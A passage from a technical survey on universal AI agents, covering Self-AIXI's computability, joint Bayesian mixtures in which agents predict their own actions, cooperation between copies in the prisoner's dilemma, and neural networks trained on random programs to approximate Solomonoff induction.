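With a limit-computable oracle, this version of Self-AIXI is also limit-computable, meaning that a program's estimates of the agent's action probabilities converge to the correct values. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two reasons why standard AIXI is not limit-computable. One is that no program can reliably detect ties between actions. The other is that an older, "iterative" definition of value includes only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts. If the Bellman equations define value instead, a limit-computable agent can come within any fixed ε of the optimum. The paper's upper bound for the exact optimum is one level higher in the hierarchy of incomputable problems.

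Self-AIXI is limit-computable because of its oracle-based class of environments, not because of self-prediction. AIXI also becomes limit-computable with this class, because the oracle fills in missing probabilities and breaks ties for it too. Wyeth and Hutter consider this "reflective AIXI" an underappreciated design and note that no one has shown as good a computability result for the original AIXI. Unlike Self-AIXI, reflective AIXI still has to search.

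None of these results yields a practical algorithm. At stage 10 of the search for an oracle, each of 10 entries can take 1,025 values, which gives about 10³⁰ possible tables, and ten queries are far too few to describe an agent's beliefs. The algorithm may also revise any table at a later stage, and no general test shows when the revisions have ended, so an agent that acts on the current table could be relying on answers that later prove inconsistent. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical" but hope that its computable approximations will lead to practical methods. Wyeth and Hutter see reflective AIXI's assumption of unlimited computation as its main limitation.

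## Agents that predict their actions and the world together

A reflective oracle lets Self-AIXI include its own policy in its self-model. But the agent still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it never treats its actions as evidence about the environment. It therefore ignores useful evidence when the environment contains a copy of it, because the copy will probably do whatever the agent does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, instead uses a single mixture to predict both the agent's actions and its environment. Wyeth independently arrived at a similar agent. Both designs treat the agent as part of the world it predicts, an approach known as embedded agency.

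### A mixture over universes

Meulemans and colleagues define a universe λ as a probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each universe therefore includes a policy, λ(a | h), and an environment, λ(e | h, a), which may contain other agents. The joint mixture ρ averages a class of universes:

ρ(a | h) = Σ_λ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

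The top line is the agent's self-model, and the bottom line predicts the next percept. Both use the same weights, which Bayes' rule updates after every action as well as after every percept. For an action, the update is

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Self-AIXI predicts the next percept using the weights w(ν | h), which do not depend on the current action. In the joint mixture, an action can affect the prediction in two ways. It may cause a different percept within each universe, and it changes how plausible each universe is.

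The simplest agent of this kind takes the action with the highest Q-value:

Q_ρ(h, a) = Σ_e ρ(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V_ρ(hae) ]

V_ρ is the expected reward if ρ keeps generating both the actions and the percepts. Like Self-AIXI, this agent optimizes one action and predicts the rest. Meulemans and colleagues also define an agent that plans all its future actions optimally, treating ρ(e | h, a) as its environment, and they call its policy an embedded best response. This agent plans without the self-model, but its own actions still count as evidence when it predicts percepts.

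If the prior weight of every universe is the product w(π) · w(ν), the joint mixture splits into Self-AIXI's ζ and ξ, and the one-step agent behaves exactly like Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues measure departures from this case by the "degree of functional similarity":

S(λ) = log₂ [ w(λ) / ( w(π) · w(ν) ) ]

Suppose the agent considers 100 policies equally likely, both for itself and for another player. With separate beliefs about the two, it gives each pair of policies a weight of 1/10,000. If it is certain that the other player is its copy, it gives each matching pair a weight of 1/100 instead, so S is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

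This number is also the difference between the two log-loss bounds. The joint mixture needs at most 6.6 bits more than the true universe to encode the history, compared with 13.3 bits for the separate mixtures. But these are upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that S can be large even when both methods make identical predictions. They prove that the joint mixture predicts at least as well as the separate mixtures on average over universes drawn from its own prior, but this doesn't show how well it predicts if that prior is badly wrong.

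### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each chooses without seeing the other's move. The agent receives these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

With separate beliefs, the probability q that the other player cooperates is the same for both of the agent's actions. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is.

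With joint beliefs, let q_C be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q_D the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Then:

Q(cooperate) = 2 q_C

Q(defect) = 1 + 2 q_D

The agent cooperates if q_C − q_D is greater than 1/2. For an exact copy, q_C is 1 and q_D is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If q_C is 0.8 and q_D is 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4, so the agent still cooperates. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting is worth 1.6, so it defects.

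No universe in the mixture needs a causal link between the two moves. Suppose the agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that both players have the same policy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the players' policies are independent draws from the same prior. Let c be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior cooperates. If the players are copies, the other player's move always matches the agent's, and otherwise it cooperates with probability c. Therefore

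q_C = α + (1 − α)c and q_D = (1 − α)c

The difference is α, so the agent cooperates in a single round if it considers a copy more likely than not.

The joint agent is therefore an evidential decision maker. Self-AIXI, with Catt and colleagues' Q-value, is causal for one step. Their Q-value omits an update. Restoring it makes the current action evidence about the agent's own policy but still not about the environment, so both versions of Self-AIXI defect here.

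### Copies that do not know they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues extend this example to repeated play. They set γ = 0, so each agent cares only about the current round but remembers earlier ones. Both agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so their moves always match, although neither knows this in advance.

If α is below 1/2, they begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection favours the copy hypothesis, which has to explain only one policy's defections, whereas the independent hypothesis has to explain the same behaviour in two separately drawn policies. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy defects for k rounds against a defector. After k rounds, the probability that the players are copies is

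α / ( α + (1 − α) m_k )

The agents cooperate once this exceeds 1/2. From then on, they continue to make matching moves, so they never return to defection.

For example, let m_k = 0.1 + 0.9/2^k, so that 10% of the prior weight belongs to policies that always defect against a defector. With α = 0.2, the probability that the other agent is a copy rises from 0.2 to 0.31, 0.43 and then 0.54, so the agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onward. With α = 0.05, the probability never exceeds about 0.34, so the agents defect forever even though they are copies. The agents eventually cooperate only if α is above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

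### Embedded equilibria

Cooperation between copies in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player that defected alone would get 3 instead of 2. Meulemans and colleagues propose two equilibrium concepts that allow for links between the players' policies.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own joint mixture, and that mixture correctly predicts the histories that occur. The agents may still be wrong about what would happen after actions they never take. In the approximate version, the predictions need only be within ε of the truth in total variation distance.

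Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents using embedded best responses converge to such approximate equilibria in repeated games where every agent sees all the moves and knows its own rewards. They assume that each agent's mixture has a grain of truth and gives every finite history a positive probability. The theorem does not determine whether the agents cooperate, because the example above converges to an equilibrium for every α.

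The other concept, an embedded equilibrium, requires common knowledge of how the players' policies are related. They may be related because the players share a design, for example. Every player uses the same probability distribution over possible universes to judge what the others would do if it took an action its policy excludes. Cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium if this distribution links their moves. If the distribution holds the other players' policies fixed, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. In repeated games, agents that all start with the same joint mixture converge to behaviour close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

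The guarantees are much weaker in general environments, where agents may see different things and have to learn their rewards. The agents still converge to a version of the subjective equilibrium that treats their private histories as correlated signals. But Meulemans and colleagues show that any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe dogmatically that departing from its policy would bring very low rewards.

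These results assume optimal planning. For agents that plan a fixed number of steps, the corresponding theorem requires the off-policy condition from the Self-AIXI proof, and the earlier counterexample shows that such agents can fail to reach the optimum at any fixed planning depth. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the condition by letting the planning depth grow without limit, which again requires a growing search.

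### Starting from a Solomonoff prior

A Solomonoff prior over universes gives more weight to universes that short programs can generate. If two agents are identical, a program needs to describe their policy only once. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rest of the universe takes 100. A universe with two agents that share this policy then takes about 1,100 bits, while a universe with two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,100.

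Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior never separates into independent beliefs about the agent and its environment, whichever universal machine defines it. For any number s, some policy and environment have a degree of functional similarity greater than s. Their proof builds both from the same complicated subroutine, so a program for the pair is much shorter than the two separate programs combined. A more general version covers other shared structures if an observer could work out the subroutine from the behaviour of either part.

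They also use oracles to show that the class of universes can contain the agents themselves. With a reflective oracle, groups of optimal planners therefore converge to the subjective equilibria for general environments. With the paper's alternative oracle, the same holds approximately for agents that plan with increasing depth and decreasing error. None of these theorems shows that agents with a Solomonoff prior cooperate.

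### A neural version

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts both actions and observations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The network first trains on 200,000 games of 100 rounds each between randomly generated players. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 more rounds, including its own moves, and estimates each action's value from the results. It then adjusts the network's action probabilities according to these values.

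Each later phase adds 20,000 games and trains a new, randomly initialized network on the old and new games together. The network thus learns to predict the improved choices, much as ζ does in Self-AIXI. However, a 100-round game does not isolate the evidential effect, because a player may also cooperate to influence the other player's later moves.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's agent, self-reflective AIXI, also uses one distribution over actions and percepts, which it gets from Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. It takes the action

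argmax_a E_ρ[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … | h, a ]

Wyeth introduces this as sequential evidential decision theory, but the formula optimizes only the current action. The agent conditions on each action as it comes up and uses ρ to predict the later ones, so it is a one-step planner like the one above.

An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, joint AIXI, applied ordinary Solomonoff induction to the combined sequence. The agent's policy is too hard to compute to be in its own hypothesis class, so its predictions can fail to converge after certain sequences of actions. It is unknown whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence. The reflective oracle solves this problem by bringing the policy into the class.

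Wyeth's main reason for predicting actions is that an agent may not fully control them, as with the robot at the nuclear disaster site. Self-reflective AIXI can learn to predict such faults. Suppose the hardware sometimes replaces the chosen action, and every action always has at least some fixed positive probability of occurring. If programs with the oracle can compute the environment, the policy and the faults, the agent's estimated Q-values converge to the true ones, including the effects of future faults. Its choices then become nearly optimal. Like the random actions in ε-greedy Self-AIXI, the faults provide evidence about actions the agent would otherwise avoid.

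Self-reflective AIXI does not correct every fault. If the hardware always swaps two actions, the agent still selects the one it prefers, and the hardware executes the other. Wyeth considers this reasonable because a decision theory should determine which action is desirable when the agent is in control.

### How different are joint and separate beliefs?

With a reflective oracle, the probabilities that ρ and Self-AIXI's separate mixtures, ζ and ξ, give to any history are within a constant factor of each other. Together, ζ and ξ form one universe in the joint class, so ρ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that they give it. Conversely, ρ's predictions of actions form one policy in Self-AIXI's policy class, and its predictions of percepts form one environment in the environment class, so ζ and ξ together give every history at least a fixed fraction of ρ's probability.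 If both fractions are at least 2^(−20), the total log-loss of the two methods on any history differs by at most 20 bits. Wyeth concludes that the choice between them is "essentially just an inductive bias".

This is compatible with the theorem that a Solomonoff prior never separates, because that theorem compares the weights of individual policy-environment pairs, while Wyeth compares the predictions of whole mixtures. Self-AIXI can make up for the missing links between its weights if its class includes an environment that behaves as if those links existed.

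Meulemans and colleagues give an example of such an environment, in which the other player always copies the agent's move. If an optimal planner with separate beliefs gives this environment a prior weight of α, it cooperates under the same condition as the joint agent. But it does so because it falsely believes that its move causes the other player's move. Self-AIXI is therefore certain to defect only if its class excludes such environments, for example because the agent knows that the players move independently.

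Meulemans and colleagues think a large α is harder to justify for this environment than for the hypothesis that the other player is a copy. However, a universal prior would also give substantial weight to a program that repeats the agent's action, because such a program is very short.

### Whether one's own action is evidence about others

A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice cannot influence its copy, and that defecting earns the agent one more point whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning treats an action as an intervention from outside the system, but an embedded agent's decision is an event within the universe, and ignoring the evidence it provides would make the agent's predictions less accurate. Their practical reason is that current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

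Accuracy alone does not determine whether the agent should cooperate, because that choice depends on q_D, which describes what would happen if the agent defected. An agent that always cooperates never tests q_D. Suppose an agent with α = 0.6 in the repeated example meets a player that always cooperates. It cooperates in the first round, sees a matching move and becomes more confident that the other player is a copy. It gets 2 in every round, although it could get 3 by defecting. Against a real copy, the same reasoning gets it 2, while two causal agents would get 1 each.

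An agent using functional decision theory instead considers what would happen if its algorithm produced a different output everywhere it runs. This also leads copies to cooperate, but it requires reasoning about a fixed algorithm doing something it does not do, and nobody has given a satisfactory mathematical definition of this. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem because their agent is uncertain which policy it is running, so it considers several actions possible.

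### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

That uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns to predict itself. If ρ gives an action zero probability, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, so the action's expected result is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give every finite history a positive probability. ρ meets this requirement if it includes a universe in which everything happens at random.

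In the limit, however, the probability of an action may still go to zero. They then define the missing prediction as the limit of a series of mixtures that do allow the action. The result can depend on which series they use, even if both series converge to certain mutual cooperation. Suppose the agent expects mutual cooperation with probability 1 − ε and mutual defection with probability ε. As ε shrinks, the agent remains certain that defecting would mean mutual defection, so it cooperates. If the remaining ε instead belongs to the outcome in which the agent defects alone, defecting is worth 3 and cooperation is no longer the best choice.

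Wyeth replies that division by zero cannot occur in self-reflective AIXI, because its prior gives every finite history a nonzero probability. But Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning brings some action probabilities very close to zero, for instance after the agent reads its own source code.

Extremely unlikely hypotheses could then determine what the agent does. Suppose an agent is almost certain that both players will cooperate. It assigns probability 10^(−6) to both players defecting and 10^(−5) to a malfunction in which it alone defects. Conditional on its defecting, the malfunction is ten times as likely as mutual defection, so q_D is about 0.91 and defecting is worth about 2.8. The agent therefore defects, even though it was almost certain that it would cooperate.

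### How far cooperation depends on the prior

In the repeated example, the value of α alone can determine whether two identical agents cooperate forever or defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large α, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

That comparison covers only one alternative at a time, but there may be around 2^1000 policies with 1,000-bit descriptions, and their combined weight can cancel a 1,000-bit advantage. The overall probability of a copy then depends mainly on how many bits the reference machine needs to specify "the same policy again" instead of "another policy". The threshold for cooperation also depends on the machine, because a policy of always defecting has a short program and may have considerable weight.

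Joint beliefs can also make dogmatic priors worse. An ordinary dogmatic prior concerns how the environment will respond to an action. An agent with joint beliefs may also take its own departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting exploration methods such as Thompson sampling, but they acknowledge that exploration can be unsafe.

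Wyeth suggests that games between copies would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle, but has not yet studied such games. Meulemans and colleagues note that the agents in their theory must all share one oracle, whose answers are consistent before play begins. They leave open how agents could reach consistent predictions of one another without such an oracle.

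## How a network is trained on random programs

All the agents described so far rely on Bayesian mixtures, which are incomputable for universal classes, but a neural network can learn to approximate such a mixture from samples. The heavy computation happens during training, and afterwards the network produces each prediction in a single pass, which researchers call amortization. If the samples come from random programs, the network approximates Solomonoff's predictor M. Like M, it predicts sequences but does not choose actions.

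### Why minimizing log-loss produces a mixture

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how one network can learn to predict many different sources. Their meta-training procedure repeats three steps:

1. Draw a source θ at random, with probability P(θ).
2. Let the source generate a sequence x.
3. Have the network predict each symbol of x from the symbols before it, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the log-loss.

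The network receives the sequence but not the identity of the source. Let π(x) be the probability it gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its predictions for the individual symbols. The expected log-loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) · (−log₂ π(x)) = −Σ_x P(x) · log₂ π(x)

where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(x | θ) is the mixture of all the sources. The right side equals the entropy of P plus the KL divergence from P to π. Training cannot change the entropy, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals P. The mixture is therefore the one predictor with the lowest possible loss.

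Like the mixtures in the earlier sections, P reweights its sources by Bayes' rule after every symbol. A network that reaches the minimum therefore adapts to each new source as it reads, even though its parameters no longer change.

To adapt in this way, the network needs a memory. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one symbol to the next, and a transformer has access to the earlier symbols in its context. For example, Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on coins with unknown biases. If all biases are equally likely, the best probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so the memory only has to keep h and n. When they plotted the network's internal states, the pattern closely resembled a grid of such counts.

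### A machine with three programs

A toy machine shows how this works for programs. It reads coin flips until they form one of three programs, and then prints four symbols:

| Program | Output | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1/2 | 500 |
| 10 | 0101 | 1/4 | 250 |
| 11 | 0011 | 1/4 | 250 |

Suppose the output so far is 00. This rules out program 10. The other two have weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the mixture gives a probability of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 that the next symbol is 0.

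A network can arrive at the same number without any information about the programs. Of 1,000 training sequences, about 750 begin with 00, and about 500 of these continue with 0. If the network predicts 0 after 00 with probability 500/750 = 2/3, its average log-loss on that prediction is 0.92 bits. If it predicts 0 with probability 0.9, its loss is lower in the 500 cases but much higher in the other 250, and the average rises to 1.21 bits.

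The mixture's expected loss over the whole sequence is 1.5 bits, with 0.81 from the second symbol, 0.69 from the third, and none from the first and fourth, which are always certain. Programs on this machine also average 1.5 bits in length, so the best predictor compresses the outputs, on average, to the length of the programs that printed them.

### Sampling from Solomonoff's prior

Ortega and colleagues mentioned random programs as one possible class of sources. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks on the outputs of a universal machine, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Their theory uses a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output from left to right, without erasing anything. Reading more of the program can therefore extend the output but never change what is already there.

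If each bit of the program is chosen by a coin flip, the probability that the output begins with x is M(x) by definition, so sampling from M is much easier than computing it. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of samples that begin with x converges to M(x).

In practice, a program may run forever, and there is no limit to the length of programs or outputs. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore stop the machine after s steps, allow programs of at most L bits, and end the output after n symbols. For strings x of at most n symbols, this gives a computable version of the prior:

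M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p of at most L bits whose output begins with x within s steps

Raising the limits only adds programs to the sum, so the result approaches M from below. The limits can also grow during training, so that later samples run longer than earlier ones.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) instead uses a prefix-free machine for the same purpose, feeding it random bits until it halts. This gives a universal distribution over complete finite strings rather than the beginnings of sequences.

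### Outputs that end early

Some programs print a few symbols and then halt or loop forever without printing anything more. M(000) and M(001) therefore add up to less than M(00). A network's probabilities for the next symbol, however, always add up to 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues mainly aim for a normalized version of M, which rescales the predictions at each step:

M_norm(a | x) = M(xa) / Σ_b M(xb)

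This version keeps Solomonoff's convergence guarantee.

Training a network on random programs requires a small change to the loss. Most networks train on sequences of equal length, so Grau-Moya and colleagues pad short outputs with arbitrary symbols. They count the loss only up to the end of the real output, so the padding doesn't affect training.

Suppose program 11 on the toy machine stops after printing 00. Of the 750 samples that begin with 00, 500 continue with 0 and 250 end. If the loss stops at the end of the output, only the 500 count at the third symbol, so the network learns the normalized prediction, which is 0 with probability 1. If the padding consisted of 1s and the loss included it, the network would learn to predict 1 with probability 1/3, even though no program prints a 1 there.

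Grau-Moya and colleagues also describe two alternatives. The first is to pad short outputs with a special end marker, which teaches the network the original M, including the missing probability. In the toy example, the marker would get a probability of 1/3 after 00. They advise against training on the marker if the output ended only because of the time limit, since the program might have printed more. The second is to discard short outputs, but this also changes earlier predictions. Without the 250 short samples, the probability that the second symbol is 0 falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

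### When the network converges

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in the samples converge to M_{s,L,n}, or to its normalized version, as the number of samples grows. They converge to M itself if the limits grow too.

A network will converge to the same predictions only if it also has enough capacity to represent the target distribution and training finds that representation. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions "unrealistic" and note that convergence follows from them tautologically. They add that unlimited data is hard to obtain in practice.

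Even under these assumptions, a network with a fixed context of n symbols learns M's predictions only for sequences up to that length. Its context would have to keep growing during training for it to approach M on sequences of any length.

### Drawing programs from other distributions

Programs made of fair coin flips are mostly uninteresting, so it would be more efficient to favour some programs over others. Theorem 9 of the same paper gives conditions under which this preserves universality. Let Q(q) be the probability that the random bits fed to a universal machine U begin with q. Replacing the usual weight 2^(−|q|) with Q(q) gives a generalized prior:

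M^Q_U(x) = Σ Q(q), summed over the programs q whose output on U begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete. The theorem has three conditions:

- Q is a computable measure. A program can compute its probabilities, and Q(q0) + Q(q1) = Q(q), so no probability goes missing.
- Q gives every finite string a positive probability.
- Along any infinite sequence of bits, the probability of the first n bits goes to zero as n grows.

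Under these conditions, M^Q_U is exactly the ordinary Solomonoff prior of another universal machine V. It is therefore a Bayesian mixture over the whole of Solomonoff's class, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call strong universality. Dominance alone is weaker. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a distribution that dominates every member of the class without being such a mixture. That distribution gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each as the first symbol, which leaves no probability for programs that never print.

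The proof of Theorem 9 uses arithmetic coding, a compression method that represents strings as intervals between 0 and 1. With fair coin flips, a string of k bits has an interval of length 2^(−k). For example, the string 0 has the interval from 0 to 1/2, and 10 has the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. Under Q, the string q has an interval of length Q(q).

Suppose Q makes the first bit 0 with probability 3/4. The interval for a first bit of 0 then runs from 0 to 3/4, which is the combined interval of the fair-coin strings 0 and 10. A decoder can read fair coin flips and produce a 0 if they begin with 0 or 10, and a 1 if they begin with 11. Continuing this way, it turns fair bits into bits with the distribution Q. The second and third conditions make the conversion reversible by ensuring that the cumulative distribution function of Q is strictly increasing and has no jumps.

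The machine V decodes its input in this way and runs U on the result, so fair coin flips fed to V produce the same distribution of outputs as bits from Q fed to U. To show that V is universal, Grau-Moya and colleagues construct an opening segment for programs run on U. This segment reverses the decoding and passes the original bits to an ordinary universal machine. It has to refer to its own text to do this, which a standard theorem about self-referring programs allows. If V's input begins with bits that decode to this segment, V can run any program that follows.

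Grau-Moya and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a string's extensions have less total probability than the string itself. In their example, Q(q) = 4^(−|q|), so the two one-symbol extensions of any string together have half its probability. On a sequence of fair coin flips, the resulting predictor infinitely often gives the actual next symbol a probability below 1/3, while the probability M gives it converges to 1/2.

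The choice of Q still matters, because V is a different reference machine and may need much longer programs for some sequences. The theorem also concerns the prior without limits on time or length. With these limits, Q affects which patterns appear in the training data at all.

### BrainPhoque

For their experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues designed a small programming language called BrainPhoque. It is a variant of BrainF*ck, a minimal language from 1993 that can nevertheless express any computation if memory is unlimited. A BrainPhoque program works on a row of memory cells that all start at 0. Each cell holds one of 17 values, and adding 1 to the highest value returns it to 0. There are seven instructions:

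| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| < and > | Move one cell to the left or right |
| + and − | Add or subtract 1 in the current cell |
| [ and ] | Repeat the instructions in between until the current cell is 0 at the opening bracket |
| . | Print the value of the current cell |

The program `+[.]` sets a cell to 1 and prints it forever. If all seven instructions are equally likely, one random program in 7⁴ = 2,401 begins this way. The program `+[.>.<]`, which prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, has three more instructions and is therefore 7³ = 343 times rarer. This is the usual preference for short programs, except that each extra instruction divides the probability by 7, instead of each extra bit dividing it by 2.

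In BrainF*ck, a program can skip long blocks between brackets, so generating the full text in advance would waste effort on instructions that never run. BrainPhoque instead draws each instruction only when the machine reaches it. At an opening bracket, the machine enters or skips the block depending on the value of the current cell, and it draws instructions only for the path it takes. If it later returns to the same bracket and the cell's value sends it the other way, it draws that path then. It ignores unmatched closing brackets, so every random program is valid. Each program runs for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 output symbols.

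With uniform sampling, only about one program in 5,000 (0.02%) printed anything other than a simple regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues filtered out the programs with boring outputs and fitted a statistical model to the rest. The model samples each instruction based on the previous two. Sampling programs from it raised the share of interesting ones to 2.5%, which they report as a 137-fold improvement. Generating one million interesting programs would then take about 40 million samples instead of 5 billion.

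The model raises the average probability of the print instruction from 0.14 to 0.27 and uses fewer brackets. It almost never puts + next to − or < next to >, because these pairs cancel out. Theorem 9 covers this kind of model as long as every instruction's probability stays above zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues had not yet retrained their networks on the new programs when they reported the improvement.

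### Three gaps between M and a trained network

A trained network differs from M because of the limits on the programs, the finite number of samples, and the network's own limitations. More training data can directly reduce only the difference caused by the finite number of samples.

Limiting steps, program length and output length replaces M with M_{s,L,n}. Programs within the limits keep their full weight, so the usual guarantee still holds for the sequences they print. For example, the seven-instruction program above has a weight of 7^(−7), or about 2^(−19.7). An exact predictor based on the limited prior would therefore make at most 19 wrong guesses on the program's 256 symbols.

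Slower programs lose this protection. To print all 256 symbols within 1,000 steps, a program must average fewer than four steps per symbol. One that needs ten steps per symbol prints only 100 symbols before the time limit, so all the training data after the 100th symbol comes from faster programs. Raising s lets more of the slower programs print all 256 symbols in time.

Finite sampling replaces M_{s,L,n} with the frequencies in the training data. On the toy machine, 1,000 samples give an estimate of the probability of 2/3 with a standard error of about 0.017. A universal machine has far more programs to cover. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences (500,000 steps of 128 sequences each). With uniform sampling, a particular program of nine instructions would appear between one and two times on average, and one of ten instructions would have only about a 20% chance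 of appearing at all.

A network that matched the sample frequencies perfectly would be a poor predictor, because it would give probability zero to every sequence outside the training data. Li and Teng (2026) point out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that the expected KL divergence can be infinite for this reason, however large the finite sample. To predict new sequences well, the network has to generalize from its samples, and the convergence results do not explain how it would do this. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not address the theory of generalization, but they cite evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before training, which would help.

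The network's depth and context limit what it can compute from the samples. A network with s layers could directly simulate programs that run for s steps, if it were wide enough to follow many programs at once. The largest transformer that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained had six layers, while their programs ran for up to 1,000 steps. They note that networks may find shortcuts. Transformers can represent T steps of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, using a depth that grows only with the logarithm of T. However, a universal machine has no fixed limit on its memory. Letting a network write out intermediate steps before it answers also gives it more sequential computation.

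Even a network with enough capacity may not reach the best available parameters in training. Li and Teng separate representation error from optimization error. Representation error is the smallest KL divergence that any setting of the parameters could achieve, and optimization error is how far the loss after training is above the lowest possible loss on the samples.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects of finite data, limited capacity and imperfect optimization in a single "amortization gap", the KL divergence between the exact mixture's prediction and the network's prediction after a given history. If the exact mixture is the one that generated the training data, M_{s,L,n}, the gap does not include the effect of the limits on programs, because a network with no gap would still only match M_{s,L,n}.

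A low log-loss is also weak evidence that a network weights programs as M does. On the toy machine, a network that predicts 0 with probability 0.6 after 00, instead of 2/3, has a log-loss only about 0.01 bits per sequence higher, even though it weights the two remaining programs 3 to 2 instead of 2 to 1. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is necessary for broad predictive ability but is not enough to show that a model approximates Solomonoff induction. It favours estimating the prior directly by systematically running small machines and counting how often each output appears, though this works only for small outputs. Log-loss is also an average over the training distribution, so a network can score well overall and still predict badly on sequences from rare programs.

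## What networks trained on random programs have learned

Nobody can measure directly how close a network comes to M, because M is incomputable. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore trained networks on two simpler kinds of data as well as on random programs. For one of the simpler kinds, they could compute the ideal predictor and compare the networks with it.

They tested five architectures: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory), a recurrent network with a stack, a recurrent network with a tape, and a transformer. They trained each architecture at three sizes, and each size three times from different random starting values. The training sequences were at most 256 symbols long.

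Their main measure is regret, the expected extra log-loss compared with a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities. Cumulative regret adds this up over the sequence. Suppose the source is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A predictor that always assigns heads a probability of 50% has a regret of 0.28 bits per flip, or 71 bits over 256 flips. A predictor that estimates the bias by counting has a total regret of about 4 bits, mostly from the early flips. Even the best predictor has some regret if it has to infer the source from the data.

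### Sources with a known optimum

The first kind of data came from variable-order Markov sources, which produce each symbol by tossing one of several coins, chosen according to the most recent symbols. For example, a source might use one coin if the last symbol was 0, another if the last two were 01, and a third if they were 11. These contexts form a tree, which could be up to 24 symbols deep in the experiments. The ideal predictor is context tree weighting, the algorithm Catt and colleagues used in their small agent, because it computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all such trees.

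On 6,000 new sequences, the largest transformer matched the cumulative regret of context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came very close. In an example sequence, the transformer's predictions nearly matched the exact ones. Larger networks did better in every architecture. The plain recurrent network and the one with a tape did worst.

Genewein and colleagues describe a similar result for coins whose bias changes without notice. Over 256 flips, the total regret of trained LSTMs and transformers differed from that of the exact Bayesian predictor by hundredths of a bit. Networks trained under one assumption about when the bias changes did worse on data generated under another, as the exact algorithm for the first assumption does.

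These experiments confirm that training on log-loss can produce an accurate Bayesian mixture, and that the mixture's prior comes from the training data. But the mixtures cover far fewer hypotheses than M, and the networks matched them only on the kind of data used in training.

### Algorithmic tasks and random programs

The second kind of data consisted of 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They come from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the memory they require: a fixed number of states, a stack, a finite tape or an infinite tape. Earlier work had trained a separate network for each task, but Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on all 15 at once. Each sequence contained several inputs with their outputs, and only the predictions of the outputs counted. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

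The exact optimum for random programs is infeasible to compute, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on M's log-loss. They took the program that generated each test sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and computed the shortened program's prior probability. M adds up the weights of all programs that print the sequence, so its log-loss in bits cannot exceed the negative base-2 logarithm of this one program's probability. For `+[.]`, which prints 1 forever, the bound is 4 × log₂ 7, or 11.2 bits.

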